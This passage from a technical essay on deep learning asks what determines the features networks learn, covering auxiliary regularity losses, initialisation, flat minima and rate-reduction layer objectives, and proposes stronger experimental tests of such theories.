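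Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar problems. They report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they argue that better coverage of the examples could hide the same fractured features. That is possible, but it makes the idea hard to refute from a model's answers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the underlying problem in causal terms, as two representations that can match on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on them.

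Two members of the same team have since tried to produce more orderly features with gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a term to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\,L_{\text{aux}}.$$

$L_{\text{aux}}$ is the error of a second network that compresses and reconstructs the main network's features. In one version, applied to a picture of a butterfly, the second network compresses each neuron's activity over 65,536 pixels into two numbers. The method first rescales every neuron's activity to a standard variance, so the main network has to reduce the error by making its features more regular rather than smaller. The weight $\lambda(t)$ starts at zero and grows, which gives the main network time to begin learning the task.

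The network drew nearly the same butterfly with or without the extra term, but the term made its hidden features more regular. The drawing task alone therefore did not determine the features. The team also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, it fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but typically needed tens of thousands more to solve new ones. Adding the extra term cut the number of steps to about a twelfth (the median over eight runs). This count excludes the work of training the second network, and the team chose the settings by trial and error. Still, the result is better evidence than the pictures that orderly features help learning. Sheppard and colleagues mention other work from 2026 that tries to explain regular features in picture-drawing networks through depth and sparsity.

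### What else selects the features

If many networks score equally well on the objective, something else must determine which one training finds. For example, a model with two weights might predict $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and have a single training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 give zero loss. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount because their gradients are equal.

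| Training | Weights found | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Start from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Start from (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Start from (0, 0), with steps three times larger for $w_1$ | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Force the two weights to be equal | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Add the example (1, 0) with target 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |

The rows change the initialisation, the optimiser, the architecture and the data in turn, and every resulting model fits the original example perfectly. The loss on this example therefore cannot by itself explain the prediction on (1, 0).

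Architecture affected the learned representations when Tschannen and colleagues compared convolutional and fully connected encoders. Sharing weights across positions rules out many solutions available to a fully connected network. Initialisation also matters for MCR², because the number of dimensions for each class can differ between local maxima, and the starting point helps determine which maximum gradient ascent reaches.

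Liu and colleagues offer a mechanism for the optimiser's influence. A language model's loss stays above zero even at its minimum because the next word is never fully predictable, so each batch of text still gives the weights a random push. They prove that, with very small steps, these pushes gradually move the weights towards flatter minima, where the loss curves upwards less steeply. They measure curvature by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight.

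They also show why a flat minimum might have better features. Suppose a small transformer must fill in a missing bracket in a balanced sequence. It can use two neurons that count opening and closing brackets, or combine many random neurons whose outputs largely cancel. Both solutions have zero loss, but the counting solution is flatter. It also works on the new task of measuring how unbalanced a sequence is.

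In the experiments, flatness and useful features went together. On a third grammar task, the standard model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model trained to have poor features had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. However, the theorem applies to plain stochastic gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the curvature but not the output. Flatness may help to select the features, but it is unlikely to fully explain which features a network learns.

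The training data can determine which features a network learns when the loss does not, as in the last row of the table. Kumar and colleagues ask, but did not test, whether a network trained to draw many different skulls would eventually represent their symmetry only once, because that would be the simplest way to draw them all. The order of the examples may also matter. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it could develop a separate, rough version of arithmetic for calculus.

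### From the last layer to the layers before it

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish for ordinary networks, because the training loss depends on the intermediate features only through the final output. For example, in the network that tells whether two bits differ, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights in layer 1 by 3 and dividing its weight in the final readout by 3 leaves all four answers unchanged. With the four vectors rescaled to the same total squared length as before, rate reduction is still 0.255 after the linear layer, but after the ReLU it drops from 0.294 to 0.258. The ReLU's layer gain therefore falls from 0.039 to 0.003. With a factor of 10, the gain is −0.001, so the training loss does not determine even whether the layer's gain is positive.

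ReduNet avoids this problem by design. CRATE doesn't, and Hu and colleagues' curves showed that training can make its layer objective worse. Buchanan and colleagues claim more broadly that residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers can all be interpreted as algorithms that compress their data step by step. Their resemblance to such algorithms is weak evidence for this particular objective, because a small gradient step on any smooth function has the form $x+F(x)$, so a skip connection fits many other objectives equally well.

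A measure that improves steadily with depth is also weak evidence. If the last layer has a better value than the input, the average layer gain must be positive, whatever the network optimises. Many measures also improve together. In the earlier example, turning two classes from 45° to 90° apart raises all of these:

| Measure | 45° apart | 90° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reduction (nats) | 0.168 | 0.294 |
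| Matrix-based entropy (nats) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| OLE objective | −0.215 | 0 |

Anyone who plotted just one of these measures could conclude that the layer was optimising it. Such trends can also appear in untrained networks, where training can't be the cause, as Alain and Bengio found with their probes and Hu and colleagues found with sparse rate reduction.

Steady compression can also arise without a layer objective. Wang and colleagues review an earlier proof that the layers of deep linear classifiers progressively compress each class and separate it from the others, even though those layers are matrices that were not designed to improve a coding rate. They also mention studies in which the dimension of the features first rose quickly with depth and then fell. Anyone who claims that every layer compresses would need to explain the initial rise.

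### Stronger tests

A better way to test a layer objective is to look for changes that improve it but not rival measures. In the earlier example, a layer spreads two perpendicular classes from one dimension each into two. Rate reduction rises if ε is small enough, but the OLE objective stays at zero and the scatter within each class gets worse. If trained layers regularly made this kind of change, and the same layers with random weights did not, that would be much better evidence for rate reduction than a rising curve.

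A researcher can also test the direction of a layer's step by comparing the layer's actual gain on a given input with the largest gain possible from a step of the same length. A rise in the objective alone shows very little, because any small enough step within 90° of the gradient produces one. A layer that achieves 2% of the possible gain may be raising the objective only as a side effect. As with any measure of layer gain, the features must be on a common scale.

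Changing the objective, as in the comparison of MCR² with cross-entropy, gives the most direct evidence about whether it causes the learned features. One could test the theory's finer predictions in a similar way. With 64 output features instead of 128, ten perpendicular classes have room for only about six dimensions each on average, so the number of dimensions per class should roughly halve. If it stayed above ten, either training did not reach the maximum or the theory is wrong about these networks. Changing the class sizes would test what determines which of the many maxima training reaches.

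Researchers can also search for optima that lack the pattern. Liu and colleagues did this by training a model to keep its loss but lose its useful features, and Tschannen and colleagues did it with their invertible encoder. If such a search fails despite serious effort, we have more reason to believe that the optima share the pattern. Ordinary training from several random starts is a weaker test, since the runs may all be biased toward the same optima.

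Finally, researchers should derive a theory's predictions before measuring the network, preferably for an architecture that was not used to develop the theory. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) is a useful example, although its theory concerns the features inside language models and not a training objective. The theory predicts that many features found by a small sparse autoencoder should also appear in all larger ones trained on the same data. About 70% of the features recovered by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches at all five larger sizes. The study also compared autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, with principal components as a baseline for judging how much overlap counts as a success. Between 26% and 59% of features were shared, compared with at most 15% for the baseline.
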